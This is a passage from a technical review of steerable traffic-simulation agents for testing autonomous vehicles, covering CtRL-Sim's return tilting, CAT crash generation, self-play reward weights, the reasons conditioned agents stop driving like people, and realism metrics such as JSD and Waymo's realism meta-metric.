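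Because the action depends on the tilt only through the drawn return, the agent's actions at that step change by no more than the returns do. This is an advantage, but the smallest change can still be large: in the two-outcome example, the divergence is 0.08 at κ = −2 and 2.1 at κ = −5. The argument also takes the prediction p as given, and it applies to the returns drawn for the agent, which may differ from the returns it gets when outcomes depend on luck or on other drivers.

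### When a strong tilt finds an empty bin

Tilting relies most on the predicted probabilities of very unlikely bins, which are the least reliable. A network like this gives some probability to each of its 350 bins, including bins that no driver in a comparable scene ever reached. Training doesn't set these tiny probabilities precisely, because telling one in a million from one in a hundred million would take an enormous number of examples. Normally this doesn't matter, since the program almost never draws such a bin.

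Now add one to the two-outcome example, with a return of −1 and a probability of one in a million. Tilting changes the three probabilities as follows:

| κ | Normal drive | Crash | Spurious bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| −2 | 93% | 7% | 0.005% |
| −5 | 40% | 59% | 0.9% |
| −10 | 0.1% | 31% | 69% |
| −25 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

The spurious bin becomes more likely than the crash at about κ = −9.2, where exp(−κ) reaches 10,000, the ratio of their original probabilities. Beyond that point, the agent mostly acts on a return that never appears in the data, so the network has no examples of what a driver does before such a return. The new prediction still diverges as little as possible from the original for its average return, but no real driving in that scene produces that average.

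This may explain a failure that *CtRL-Sim* reports. With κ = −50 for vehicle collisions, an agent drove erratically and implausibly, which the paper attributes to the extreme value pushing the model out of distribution. It recommends keeping κ between −25 and 25, where it found the behaviour generally more plausible. The thresholds in the table don't apply to the CtRL-Sim model, since its returns and probabilities differ.

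### What changing κ does to the driving

The researchers tested this range in 1,000 scenes. In each, the model controlled one moving vehicle whose goal lay within 10 metres of another moving road user, and all other road users followed their recorded paths. Raising κ from −25 to 25 fairly steadily reduced collisions and off-road events and increased the number of agents that reached their goals. Because the other road users couldn't brake or swerve to avoid the controlled vehicle, some of these collisions would not have happened in reactive traffic.

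A mild upward tilt does not seem to reduce realism. With κ = 10 for all three rewards and up to eight controlled vehicles per scene, collisions fell from 5.8% to 5.3% and off-road events from 11.8% to 11.0%. The researchers measured realism with the Jensen-Shannon distance (JSD), which compares two histograms and is zero when they are identical. Averaged over speed, turning rate, acceleration and distance to the nearest vehicle, and multiplied by 100, it fell from 8.1 to 7.9. The logged drivers hardly ever crash, so steering the agents away from crashes also corrects some of the model's own mistakes.

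The Waymo data consists mostly of uneventful driving, so it contains fewer examples to support downward tilts. The researchers therefore gave the model extra training on crashes.

### Borrowing crashes from CAT

The crashes came from a generator by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*. It starts from a logged scene with two cars that interact, one of which becomes the attacker. A motion predictor proposes 32 paths that the attacker might take over the next eight seconds, each with a probability. CAT then gives path i the score

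P(path i) · Σ_j P(drive j) · c_ij

where the sum runs over recent drives of the vehicle under test through the same scene. If the two cars would first overlap at time step k, c_ij is 0.99 to the power k, and if they never would, it is 0. The first factor favours paths that the predictor considers plausible, and the sum favours paths that lead to an early crash. The simulator replays the path with the highest score.

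In 100 test scenes, with five recent drives to work from, CAT's attack succeeded 91% of the time against a vehicle that replayed its log, 86% against a rule-based driver and 69% against a policy trained by reinforcement learning. It took about three seconds per scene, compared with two and a half minutes for an earlier method that searched for dangerous traffic by gradient descent. However, CAT fixes the attacker's path before the simulation starts, so the attacker can't react if the vehicle under test brakes.

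CtRL-Sim used CAT to generate 3,577 scenes, about 60% of which contained a collision. It then fine-tuned its model on these and an equal number of ordinary scenes, which took half an hour on one GPU. At κ = −25, the fine-tuned model caused 2.1 times as many collisions and 1.8 times as many off-road events as the base model.

The fine-tuned model also responds if the tester applies the tilt partway through. Its agents collided in 14.5% of cases without tilting, 18.2% with κ = −10 for only the last four seconds, and 28.9% with κ = −10 from the start. A tester could let the agent drive normally and then make it more dangerous, but a crash seems to take some time to set up. Even with the tilt on throughout, about seven agents in ten didn't collide, so the tester can't count on a crash in any particular run.

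### How the adversaries compare

The most informative test placed a steered adversary against a planner, which was itself a CtRL-Sim agent tilted towards good driving. The researchers ran 1,000 scenes from a held-out set of two-car interactions:

| Adversary | κ | Planner collides with it (%) | Adversary's JSD (× 100) | Speed at collision (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −10 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 7.4 |
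| Base model | 10 | 8.7 | 10.3 | 8.3 |
| Fine-tuned model | −10 | 33.8 | 17.4 | 6.3 |
| Fine-tuned model | 10 | 18.5 | 12.6 | 6.1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 50 | 12.8 | 15.6 | 6.0 |
| CAT | none | 61.4 | 18.7 | 6.9 |

Moving κ from 10 to −10 raises the base model's collision rate by only 1.3 percentage points, compared with 15.3 for the fine-tuned model. So most of the control in this test comes from the crashes added in fine-tuning, and tilting can only select among behaviours in the training data.

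Realism is worse at both ends of the fine-tuned model's range. Unsurprisingly, an agent asked to crash drives less like the people in the logs. But the JSD also rises from 12.6 to 15.6 as κ goes from 10 to 50, so asking strongly for good outcomes distorts the driving too. An agent that maximises its distance from everything won't follow other cars closely or pass near parked ones, as people do. Only three settings were tested, none of them at zero, so the most realistic one could lie anywhere between −10 and 50.

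Fine-tuning makes ordinary driving worse, and tilting doesn't undo this. The base model at κ = 10 had fewer collisions than the fine-tuned model at κ = 50 (8.7% against 12.8%) and a much lower JSD (10.3 against 15.6), although *CtRL-Sim* cites the drop in collisions at κ = 50 as evidence that the fine-tuned model largely retains its ability to drive well. A frontier analysis would reject the fine-tuned model at that setting because the base model does better on both measures. The base model is therefore the better choice for ordinary traffic, with the fine-tuned one reserved for adversaries.

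The comparison with CAT is less clear-cut. CAT caused almost twice as many collisions as the fine-tuned model at κ = −10, and its JSD was only slightly worse. The CtRL-Sim paper cites CAT's higher speed at collision as evidence that CAT's crashes are less realistic, but CtRL-Sim's own base model collides at even higher speeds. The stronger argument for CtRL-Sim is that its agents react and that a tester can choose how dangerous they are.

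A user study supports the claim about realism. The researchers showed 24 people pairs of videos of the same scene, one with a CtRL-Sim adversary and one with a CAT adversary, and asked in which video the highlighted car drove more like a human. CtRL-Sim received 123 votes and CAT 69, with 79 ties. Excluding ties, CtRL-Sim received 64% of the votes, though the researchers call this result less conclusive than their pilot study's. Viewers only compared the two adversaries, so they could prefer one while finding neither convincing.

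Fine-tuning can also work without CAT. In another experiment, the researchers tilted the base model downwards, kept 5,000 runs in which the agent hit a vehicle and 5,000 in which it hit a road edge, and trained on those along with ordinary scenes. The resulting model gave similar control. This removes the need for an outside generator, but the model learns to crash from its own simulated crashes, so any sim-native behaviour in those crashes could become more common.

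### A tilt of −50 without added crashes

In the supplement to a later project, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, in *Scenario Dreamer*, tested stronger tilting. Their system generates new road scenes and uses a version of CtRL-Sim, with a different set of actions and no training on crashes, to drive the traffic in them. They ran it in 1,000 Waymo scenes against a rule-based planner, once with κ = 10 and once with κ = −50:

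| Measure | κ = 10 | κ = −50 |
|---|---|---|
| Planner collides with an agent (%) | 4.9 | 11.9 |
| Agents collide with each other (%) | 6.2 | 10.9 |
| JSD for speed (× 100) | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| JSD for turning rate (× 100) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| JSD for acceleration (× 100) | 20.1 | 26.1 |
| JSD for distance to nearest vehicle (× 100) | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Rowe and colleagues conclude that the tilted agents still drive realistically because the JSD rises only modestly. That is fair for three of the four measures, but the JSD for acceleration rises by almost a third, and acceleration is where one would expect a driver who brakes late or accelerates hard into a gap to stand out. An average over the four measures would rise from 6.4 to 8.0 without showing where the change occurred.

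At κ = −50, the planner's collision rate more than doubled without any added crashes, which suggests that tilting alone can have a stronger effect than it had on the base model at κ = −10. But the original model drove erratically at −50. The supplement reports no tests between 10 and −50, so it doesn't show how much of the extra danger a milder setting would have produced, or how erratic the driving would have been.

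### Setting what an agent tries for

Distelzweig and colleagues' reward weights look similar to a κ for each reward, and both let a tester increase the danger without retraining, but they work differently. GigaFlow, the self-play system in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), had already used such reward weights over 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, with no human data.

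GigaFlow's reward adds up terms for reaching goals, avoiding collisions, staying on the road, comfort, lane keeping and stopping at red lights, among others. Each agent draws its weights afresh for every episode and can't see those of the others. Training teaches the policy to maximise the expected value of

Σ_t γ^t · Σ_c w_c · r_c,t

where r_c,t is reward c at step t, w_c is the agent's weight for it, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The resulting drivers range from cautious ones to ones that tend to run red lights, and a few will even drive against the traffic. *Pictura* (2026), a newer self-play simulator, uses the same kind of conditioning.

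The weights set what an agent tries to achieve, while the return in CtRL-Sim sets the outcome it should get. In the late cut-in, an agent with a collision weight of zero is not penalised for crashing. It may pull into a tiny gap because that gets it past the lorry sooner, but on an empty road it gains nothing by going near the vehicle under test. A low vehicle return specifies the closeness or the crash itself. The return is therefore a more direct way to produce collisions, but the weights are probably better for testing how the vehicle copes with a reckless driver.

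Self-play also carries different risks. It produces its own experience for every combination of weights within the training range, so a request within that range doesn't take the policy out of distribution, but nothing keeps the resulting driving close to human driving. GigaFlow scored 0.62 on the realism meta-metric without having seen the Waymo data. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues rightly call this surprisingly human-like for a policy trained without human examples. It beat several imitation models of the time, though the strong imitation model mentioned earlier scored 0.755, possibly on a different version of the metric. Of GigaFlow's score, 0.02 came from adding random noise to the simulated positions to copy the sensor noise in the logs. The result doesn't show how realism changes as a tester changes the weights.

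Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, measured how behaviour responds to changes in the weights. They built a system similar to GigaFlow on a map of Tartu in Estonia, but their model was about a tenth the size and drove considerably worse. The weight for leaving the road ranged from 0 to 1, but changing it made a difference only below 0.25, so a tester who lowered it from 0.9 to 0.4 would see no effect. Above 0.25, agents left the road equally rarely whatever their weight, presumably because they gain little from hitting the edge.

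Collisions responded more, but they usually depended on both drivers. Pairs in which both agents had a collision weight below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. Nearly half of all collisions involved at least one such agent, although only about 19% of pairs did. The most precise control was the preferred offset from the lane centre, which an agent can choose by itself. Requested offsets ranged from 0.3 metres left to 0.3 metres right, and the actual offsets clustered closely around them except at the far right, where the road edge may have left too little room.

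Anyone who varies reward weights must also choose how to distribute them. Distelzweig and colleagues found that self-play with a single simple reward produced a policy that almost never caused collisions when driving among copies of itself but did much worse among rule-based cars, and that more training didn't close the gap. They consider GigaFlow's varied weights an effective remedy, but note that it shifts the work from designing the reward to choosing the distribution of weights. A tester can't learn from self-play how many drivers in a city care little about collisions, and would have to get that number from data on real drivers.

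GigaFlow's training includes another source of danger that may be closer to how people crash. Up to 5% of its agents occasionally can't see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake sharply for no reason. Real drivers who cut in late and cause a collision have often failed to look, and agents that are indifferent to crashing or asked for a low return don't model that failure. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues added these agents to make their policy more defensive, but a tester could also hide other vehicles from an agent to simulate a driver who cuts in without noticing the car alongside.

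## Why steered agents stop driving like people

When a steered agent swerves into the vehicle under test, the rollout alone rarely shows why. The driving logs may contain too little of the behavior the tester requested. Other possible causes are the way the condition was constructed during training, the requests given to other agents, and small errors that grew over several seconds. More crash recordings would help only if the problem is missing data, so it helps to find the cause before retraining.

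### Requests that the data hardly covers

Training minimises the average error over the logged examples, so rare requests barely affect it. If one example in a thousand shows a driver pulling into a half-second gap, a policy can get every one of those wrong and still have a very low average error.

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives an upper bound on the return that a return-conditioned policy can lose through imperfect learning. The bound is proportional to 1/α, where α is the probability of the requested return in the data. At the same average training loss, the bound is therefore a hundred times as large for a request that is a hundred times rarer.

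Returns are especially hard to cover because each one sums up a whole drive. A late merge in one recording and hard braking in another don't provide an example of a drive with both. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a problem with no randomness in which a policy needs about 10^(H/2) recorded drives to learn the right first move, where H is the number of steps. For an 80-step driving scene, that would be 10^40 drives. The problem is contrived, and a network can often generalise from one return to a similar one, but half a million scenes may still contain too few examples of a very low return.

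This kind of failure usually appears as soon as the request takes effect. The agent brakes or steers for no visible reason, much as CtRL-Sim's agent drove erratically at κ = −50. A tester can check for it by moving the request away from its logged value in small steps and watching the response. If shifting a goal by two metres turns a smooth lane change into a swerve, the network is probably extrapolating. The tester can also train a second copy of the model from different random starting weights. The copies should agree where the data determines the action and disagree elsewhere, although both may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

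### Conditions that contain the future

In training, the condition is inferred from the recorded future, which contains both the driver's own choices and outside events the driver reacted to. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Igl, Shah and colleagues, 2023) calls the inferred condition a type, which may be a goal, a style or a strategy. It shows that a type that includes information about outside events can make an agent ignore what is in front of it.

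Their example is a car at a traffic light that is red half the time. Suppose that recorded drivers ignore the light 2% of the time, either going on red or stopping on green. An encoder sees the light and the action, and passes a type with two possible values to the policy. Two very different types reproduce the recordings perfectly:

| What the type records | What the policy does | Ignores the light with types from the log | Ignores the light with types drawn at random |
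|---|---|---|---|
| The action (stop or go) | Follows the type | 2% | 50% |
| Whether the driver pays attention | Obeys the light if attentive, does the opposite if not | 2% | 2% |

In the recordings, a red light and a "go" type occur together in 1% of examples. When the simulator draws types at random, regardless of the light, they occur together in 25%. Igl and colleagues call this mismatch conditional type shift. Attention doesn't cause this shift, because drivers are as likely to be inattentive at a red light as at a green one.

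The paper proves a general version for a single decision. The agent's actions depend less on the situation than the recorded drivers' actions did if the policy reproduces the training data perfectly, the type contains information about the action that the situation also provides, and the policy relies on the type as heavily in use as in training. In the example, a recorded driver's choice between stopping and going has 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the state of the light removes 0.86 bits of that uncertainty, but it removes none for an agent whose type is the action.

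The KL term in TrafficBots should discourage such leaks, since recording the action takes 1 bit and recording attention takes only 0.14 bits. But the higher threshold in TrafficBots V1.5 leaves about 1.4 bits unpenalised, which is in principle enough for a personality to include the colour of a light.

The same thing can happen in a late cut-in. Suppose the engineer takes a personality vector from a recorded driver who pulled out because the car behind eased off. If the vector also encodes that the gap opened, the agent may pull out even when the vehicle under test keeps its speed. A resulting crash would seem to be caused by an aggressive driver, even though the recorded driver was patient.

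Waiting at a green light or braking for something that isn't there is also a sign of a leak. The quickest test is to keep the type fixed and change only the outside event. If the agent stops about as often at green as at red, it is probably relying on the type instead of the light.

### Robust Type Conditioning

Igl and colleagues' remedy, Robust Type Conditioning, also trains the policy with randomly drawn types. No recording shows what the driver would have done with a random type, so the rollout can't be compared with one. They therefore use adversarial training, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish simulated actions from recorded ones, and the policy learns to produce actions that the discriminator classifies as recorded.

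Each training batch has two parts. For some of the recordings, the type comes from the encoder, and training minimises

L_rec + β · KL + λ · L_adv

L_rec and KL are the reconstruction and information terms from TrafficBots, λ is a weight, and L_adv is high when the discriminator classifies the driving as simulated. For the rest, training draws the type from the distribution that the simulator will sample from in use, and minimises only λ · L_adv.

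The policy's input doesn't indicate whether a type was inferred from a recording or drawn at random. If the policy relied on traffic-light information leaked through the type, it would reconstruct the recordings better, but it would run red lights when given random types, which the discriminator can detect. It can safely follow a turning direction or a driving style in both cases. Training therefore pushes the policy to use the type for the driver's own choices and the road for everything else.

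On the Waymo dataset, with 20 training runs per model, the results were:

| Model | Segments with a collision (%) | Time off the road (%) | Average distance from the log, best of 16 rollouts (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | 1.2 | 0.7 | – |
| Adversarial training without types | 5.4 | 0.9 | 1.34 |
| Types, without random draws in training | 35.1 | 1.8 | 1.12 |
| Robust Type Conditioning | 4.2 | 0.7 | 1.12 |

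The model that collided in 35.1% of segments also had a discriminator but trained only with types from the encoder, so the comparison is good evidence that leaked information caused most of its extra collisions. Its best of 16 rollouts came as close to the logs as the repaired model's, so a tester who measured only this distance would have seen no difference between the two models.

Removing the leak leaves some faults. The repaired model still collided more than three times as often as the recorded drivers, and a competing model that builds its types differently had a collision rate of 4.8%. Symphony, whose hand-designed lane goals avoid the leak, collided in 6.4% of segments.

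### Endpoints that reveal a waiting time

Even a goal that gives only a position can leak information about the future. If a recorded car moved only three metres in eight seconds, a goal three metres ahead may reveal that the light stayed red. Igl and colleagues warn about this. Control-ITRA had a similar problem when it placed waypoints at the ends of segments, because the model learned that every waypoint was four seconds away.

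TrafficBots' destinations, which usually lie beyond the last recorded position, are meant to avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues compared them with logged endpoints, using conditions taken from the log of the same scene:

| Condition | Vehicles that collide (%) | Run a red light (%) | Stop for no reason (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | 11.5 | 1.31 | 19.1 |
| Logged endpoint, removed on arrival | 12.3 | 1.35 | 20.2 |
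| Logged endpoint, kept after arrival | 15.1 | 1.40 | 23.3 |
| No destination | 11.8 | 1.29 | 19.3 |

They conclude that a policy given logged endpoints learns a wrong causal relationship. The results suggest this, but most of the damage comes from keeping the endpoint after the agent has arrived. If the endpoint is dropped on arrival, a policy given the endpoint does only slightly worse than one given the destination, which does hardly better than one given neither.

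The comparison probably understates the problem, because an endpoint from the same log always agrees with what the traffic lights do. A leak does damage when the goal and the lights disagree, which can happen when an engineer sets a new goal. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) also uses logged endpoints in its main goal test, but adds separate tests with different goals and manoeuvres.

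### Returns that a driver didn't earn

A driver's return depends partly on what other people do. A driver who merges into a tiny gap may get a good return because someone else braked, and a careful driver may get a bad one because the lorry ahead stopped suddenly. Return conditioning can't separate this luck from skill or recklessness.

With unlimited data, a return-conditioned policy would be

π(a | s, G) = β(a | s) · P(G | s, a) / P(G | s)

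where β(a | s) is how often recorded drivers take action a in situation s. The policy takes what recorded drivers did and favours the actions that most often came before the return G. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula for several returns at once, which is how CtRL-Sim uses them.

Suppose that 10% of drivers behind a lorry merge late and 90% wait. Merging late leads to a near-crash 5% of the time. Waiting leads to one 2% of the time, when the lorry brakes hard. Near-crashes therefore occur in 2.3% of drives, and the driver had waited in 78% of those. If a tester requests the return (total reward) associated with a near-crash, the agent will wait 78% of the time. It will have a near-crash in 2.7% of drives, only slightly more than the original 2.3%, while an agent that always merged late would have one in 5%.

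This may be one reason, along with the shortage of crashes in its data, why tilting had so little effect on CtRL-Sim's base model when it acted as an adversary. In practice, CtRL-Sim draws a new return ten times a second, so its agents get more than one chance. Luck should matter less as a crash approaches, because fewer things can still change the outcome.

More data doesn't solve the problem. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game with three actions, each taken in a third of the recorded rounds. One action always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall. When asked for a return of 1, a policy trained on these rounds chooses the gamble a third of the time, because a third of the rounds that paid 1 were lucky gambles. It averages −0.17, however many rounds it learns from.

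They also prove which requests an agent can achieve reliably. Someone who already knows what has happened and what the agent has done must learn nothing more about how its surroundings behaved from the fact that it met the request. A request for a preferred position within the lane roughly meets this condition, which is consistent with the precise control of lane position in the self-play tests on the map of Tartu. A request for a crash doesn't meet it, because knowing that two cars collided makes it more likely that the other driver failed to brake.

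Brandfonbrener and colleagues put a number on how predictable the surroundings need to be. Suppose that the requested return has a probability of at least α in the data, that the surroundings depart from their predictable course with a probability of at most ε per step, and that the target shrinks by each reward the agent collects. With rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's average return falls short of the request by at most

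ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

For an 80-step scene and a return that occurs in 1% of drives, the guarantee keeps the shortfall below 8, a tenth of the maximum, only if ε is below about one in 80,000. Traffic is far less predictable than that, so the guarantee is of little use for driving, although real agents may do much better than this worst case. The guarantee also doesn't cover CtRL-Sim, which draws a new return at each step that need not match what remains of the previous one.

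Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, sorts recorded episodes into groups that contain as little information as possible about chance events, then labels each episode with its group's average return. The policy can then learn what return a way of playing usually brings. In the puzzle game 2048, ESPER scored 0.81 out of 1, compared with 0.57 for ordinary return conditioning, and in Connect Four it scored 0.99, compared with 0.80. Both games have simpler sources of chance than traffic does.

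A tester can check how much an agent's returns depend on luck by plotting the returns it achieves against the returns requested. A flat line means the request has little effect. The tester can then repeat one request with different random draws for the neighbouring cars. If the return varies more across these draws than across requests, it mostly depends on what other drivers do.

### Requests drawn separately for each agent

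Drivers in a recording have already adjusted to each other. At a merge, one goes first and the other makes room, so their inferred types are correlated. A simulator that draws each agent's type independently loses this correlation.

Suppose that in every recorded merge exactly one of the two drivers goes first, and that each does so half the time. If the simulator draws each agent's type separately, both agents will try to go first in 25% of merges, and both will wait in another 25%. A scene with four such merges will have at least one mismatched pair 94% of the time, even though every agent has a type that was common in the data.

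Igl and colleagues point out this problem in TrafficSim, an earlier simulator that draws types independently and penalises collisions during training. They suggest that the penalty may help partly by correcting for mismatched types.

Return conditioning can also give agents targets that they cannot achieve together. A collision gives both cars a low vehicle return, so one car cannot get the return for a crash with the other while the other gets the return for a clear road. *CtRL-Sim* can draw such a pair because each agent has access to the others' earlier returns and actions, but not their current ones, when it draws its next return.

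One possible fix is to give every agent the others' conditions. Zhang and colleagues tried this in a version of TrafficBots, using conditions inferred from the log. The miss rate, the share of agents that end up too far from their recorded position, fell from 42% to 22%, but collisions rose from 11.5% to 12.8%. The approach also requires knowing every vehicle's personality and destination in advance, which nobody can supply for the vehicle under test.

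In a rollout, each mismatched agent looks reasonable on its own, but together they block each other or move into the same gap. The test is to swap types that occurred together in a recording among the agents, one by one. If conflicts increase while the overall mix of types stays the same, the types depended on each other.

### Errors that build up over a rollout

Small mistakes also accumulate in closed-loop simulation. If agents make a noticeable error in 0.1% of their steps, about 8% of them will make at least one in 80 steps, and 47% of scenes with eight agents will contain an error. An error puts the agent in a position that the recorded drivers rarely reached, so its next action is more likely to be wrong. Rahmani and colleagues add that each agent's error changes what all the others observe, and they consider stable rollouts of more than ten seconds an unsolved problem.

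Steering can increase collisions when a model has learned only to copy the next recorded action. Zhang and colleagues trained TrafficBots that way, and its vehicles collided in 33.4% of cases when given a personality and destination, compared with 21.9% without these conditions. When the model instead trained on its own rollouts, adding the conditions reduced collisions from 13.6% to 11.5%. One possible explanation for the increase under copying is that a condition inferred from the future makes the next action easier to copy, so the policy learns less about the road, which it needs once it has left the recorded path.

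Compounding errors take time to appear, so a tester can distinguish them from an impossible request by starting rollouts from the logged positions at one, three and five seconds into a scene, with the same request each time. If the agent drives normally for the first second after every start and then deteriorates, errors are compounding. If it goes wrong immediately each time, the request or the condition is more likely the cause.

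Distance from the recorded path is a poor measure of realism here. Ahmadi and colleagues argue that an agent in a dangerous situation might behave less realistically if it returns abruptly to that path. The tester should compare speeds, accelerations and gaps in each second of the rollout.

### Conventions that only the agents share

Agents trained by self-play can stop driving like people even when they aren't asked to do anything unusual. They are rewarded for arriving and not crashing, but often more than one convention achieves that. Rahmani and colleagues note that "I yield, you go" and "you yield, I go" can both be stable solutions to the same encounter. Agents that always let the car on the left go first would coordinate well with each other but might hit a human who expected something else.

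This may be partly why the self-play agents that Distelzweig and colleagues trained collided about ten times as often among rule-based cars as among copies of themselves, even after 100 billion steps of training. Adding comfort and lane keeping to the reward made the gap larger. They collided most often among replayed human drivers, but replayed cars can't react to avoid a collision, so that result isn't clear evidence that the agents clash with human conventions.

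The richer reward used for the Aggressive, Normal and Cautious profiles improved realism. In highly interactive scenes, the three profiles scored 0.68 to 0.69 on the realism meta-metric, compared with 0.64 for agents with a simple reward. The profiles' scores were close to that of the rule-based cars (0.67) and well below those of an imitation model (0.74) and the recorded drivers (0.80).

Some habits come directly from the reward, such as rushing towards a goal point. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) also reports that self-play agents may swerve too sharply to avoid collisions, and that most stop abruptly on arrival if the simulator doesn't remove them. Anchoring the training to a model of human driving raised the agents' realism score from 0.710 to 0.741.

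A tester can look for such conventions by placing one self-play agent among other kinds of traffic, ideally both rule-based cars and agents that imitate people. If the agent drives well among its own copies but badly in both other groups, it probably depends on conventions that only its copies share.

### Finding the cause

A good first step is to run each scene twice, once with agent types inferred from its log and once with sampled types. If the agents drive badly even with the inferred types, the requested types are probably not the problem, because they fit the scene and one another. The most likely cause is then compounding errors or, if the agents learned by self-play, conventions that human drivers don't share.

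If problems appear only with sampled types, the condition may contain information about the future. TrafficBots shows this pattern when Zhang and colleagues weaken its KL term. The average position error falls from 0.80 to 0.47 metres with inferred personalities, but the final position error of the best of six rollouts rises from 3.66 to 4.19 metres with sampled ones.

*CtRL-Sim* allows the same comparison for returns. With each car's logged return instead of a predicted one, cars finished 1.6 metres from their recorded endpoint rather than 2.1, but the collision rate was 5.6%, close to the 5.8% with predicted returns. The agents therefore drive about as safely without the information about the future that logged returns contain.

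Next, the tester shuffles the requests to separate three explanations that sampling mixes together. The tester takes inferred types from other, similar scenes, at first moving each scene's types as a set so that agents who interacted keep matching types. If the agents drive well with these sets but badly with sampled types, the sampler may be producing types that no recorded driver had. If they drive badly even with the complete sets, a leak is more likely. If they drive badly only when the tester also shuffles types among the agents within a scene, the types depended on each other. Goals need more care, because an agent may fail to reach a goal from another scene simply because the goal is unreachable.

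Finally, the tester should steer one agent while the others drive reactively without requests, and then steer more of them. If a single steered agent fails only when its request is far from the log, the likely cause is thin data. If it drives normally but keeps missing the requested return, luck is a better explanation. If each agent behaves well when steered alone but the scene breaks down when several are steered, the tester should look for mismatched requests or errors that spread between agents. The *CtRL-Sim* test that varied κ steered one vehicle while the others replayed the log, so it couldn't have revealed either problem.

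## Measuring whether a steered agent still drives like a person

To find out why a steered agent fails, a tester needs to be able to tell when it has stopped driving like a person. That judgment depends on which people the tester compares the agent with. Everyone in the log is usually the wrong comparison group for a steered agent, although it is the obvious choice.

Suppose a headway, the time gap to the car in front, is short if it is under a second. In an invented log, 5% of all drivers' headways are short, compared with 70% of tailgaters'. A tester asks four agents to tailgate and uses the Jensen-Shannon distance (JSD) to compare their headways with those of both groups. Computed with natural logarithms, the JSD ranges from 0 for identical histograms to 0.83 for histograms with no overlap.

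| Agent | Short headways (%) | JSD from all drivers | JSD from tailgaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the request | 5 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Tailgates half-heartedly | 30 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Tailgates exactly as people do | 70 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Overdoes it | 95 | 0.70 | 0.24 |

When realism is measured against all drivers, the agent that ignores the request to tailgate ranks first, and the agent that tailgates perfectly ranks second to last. A drop in overall realism may therefore simply reflect how rare the requested behavior is among drivers.

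Overall realism is still the right measure for agents that haven't been asked to behave in a particular way. It also works when a tester requests each behaviour as often as real drivers show it, because the requests would then not lower a perfect agent's realism score.

### Choosing the drivers to compare with

Realism given the request needs a comparison group of people who did what the agent was asked to do. A tester can build one as follows:

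1. Write the behaviour as a rule that a program can check in logs and rollouts alike. For the late cut-in, a car might have to cross the lane line less than one second ahead of the next car in its new lane.
2. Run the rule over logged scenes that the agent didn't train on, and keep every driver who satisfies it.
3. Match these drivers to the rollouts on scene type, such as the kind of road, the speed of the traffic and whether there was a slow vehicle ahead.
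4. Run the same rule over the rollouts and keep those that satisfy it. The others are failures of control.
5. Compare features that the rule doesn't mention, such as sideways speed, heading, and acceleration before and after the crossing.
6. Report the number of logged drivers in the comparison.

The second step finds fewer drivers than the size of the dataset suggests. Waymo doesn't release the futures of its test scenes, which leaves the 44,097 validation scenes. If one scene in a thousand contains a late cut-in, about 44 of them will have one. Because scenes overlap, the same driver may appear in several of these, so the tester should count each driver once.

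The tester should match drivers only on what was true before the manoeuvre began. Suppose an agent cuts in so abruptly that the car behind always brakes hard. If the tester matches on hard braking, the comparison group will contain only the most abrupt human drivers, and the agent will look normal. To test behaviour that differs from the log, *ECoSim* (2026) gives agents behavioural inputs taken from other agents in a similar context. It matches by context to choose these inputs, but the tester can use the same method to choose the human drivers for comparison.

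Dropping failed rollouts can make an agent look better than it is. An agent that leaves the road in half its attempts and cuts in perfectly in the other half would get a perfect score, so the failure rate has to be reported alongside the score.

The fifth step matters because every agent that passes the rule has a short gap by definition, so matching people on the gap is weak evidence that the agent drives like a person. The evidence is much stronger if the agent also takes as long to cross the line as people do, and speeds up or brakes as they do.

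### When few drivers did it, or none

With 44 cases, a tester can compare averages and ranges for a few features but not detailed histograms. The tester can loosen the rule, for example to gaps of up to three seconds, and look at how people's driving changes as the gap shrinks. If real drivers cross the line faster as the gap falls from three seconds to one, an agent that crosses more slowly at half a second is suspect, though this is an extrapolation from human data. The tester can also pool similar scene types, add recordings from elsewhere, or check parts of the manoeuvre separately. For example, a log with no late cut-ins at 100 km/h may still contain many quick lane changes at that speed, which show how sharply people steer.

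Finding no cases doesn't prove that nobody drives that way. Even if all 44,097 validation scenes were independent, finding none would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as one in about 15,000 scenes. The tester should label such a request "untested", but can still reject an agent that breaks physical limits or steers more sharply than anyone in the log.

A request for a crash is a special case, because the rule would retrieve mostly labelling errors. In a sample of 5,000 training scenes, Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* found a collision in 4.2% of the recorded trajectories and an off-road event in 16.3%. The dataset records ordinary driving, so almost all the collisions must be labelling errors, such as two boxes that overlap slightly. A better comparison group for a crashing agent is drivers who nearly crashed, up to the moment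 they avoided the crash.

Replacing missing human data with another reference is risky. *RIFT* (2025) tested its agents in the CARLA simulator without recordings of human drivers, and compared the agents' speeds with the simulator's preset target speeds. Agents score best on this measure by driving at the preset speed, whether or not people drive at that speed.

### The realism meta-metric

The realism meta-metric (RMM), the score in Waymo's simulation challenge, measures overall realism. Waymo's *Sim Agents* page explains that each recorded history has only one recorded future, but a simulator can produce any number of futures. The RMM therefore uses the simulated futures to estimate how probable the recorded one is.

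The simulator produces 32 rollouts of a scene. For each scored agent and each feature, such as speed, the program sorts the simulated values from all rollouts and all 80 time steps into 20 bins. It then takes the logged value at each step, looks up the share of simulated values in the same bin, and averages these shares geometrically:

RMM = Σ_d w_d · [ Π_(a,t) P_d,a(k*_d,a,t) ]^(1/|V|)

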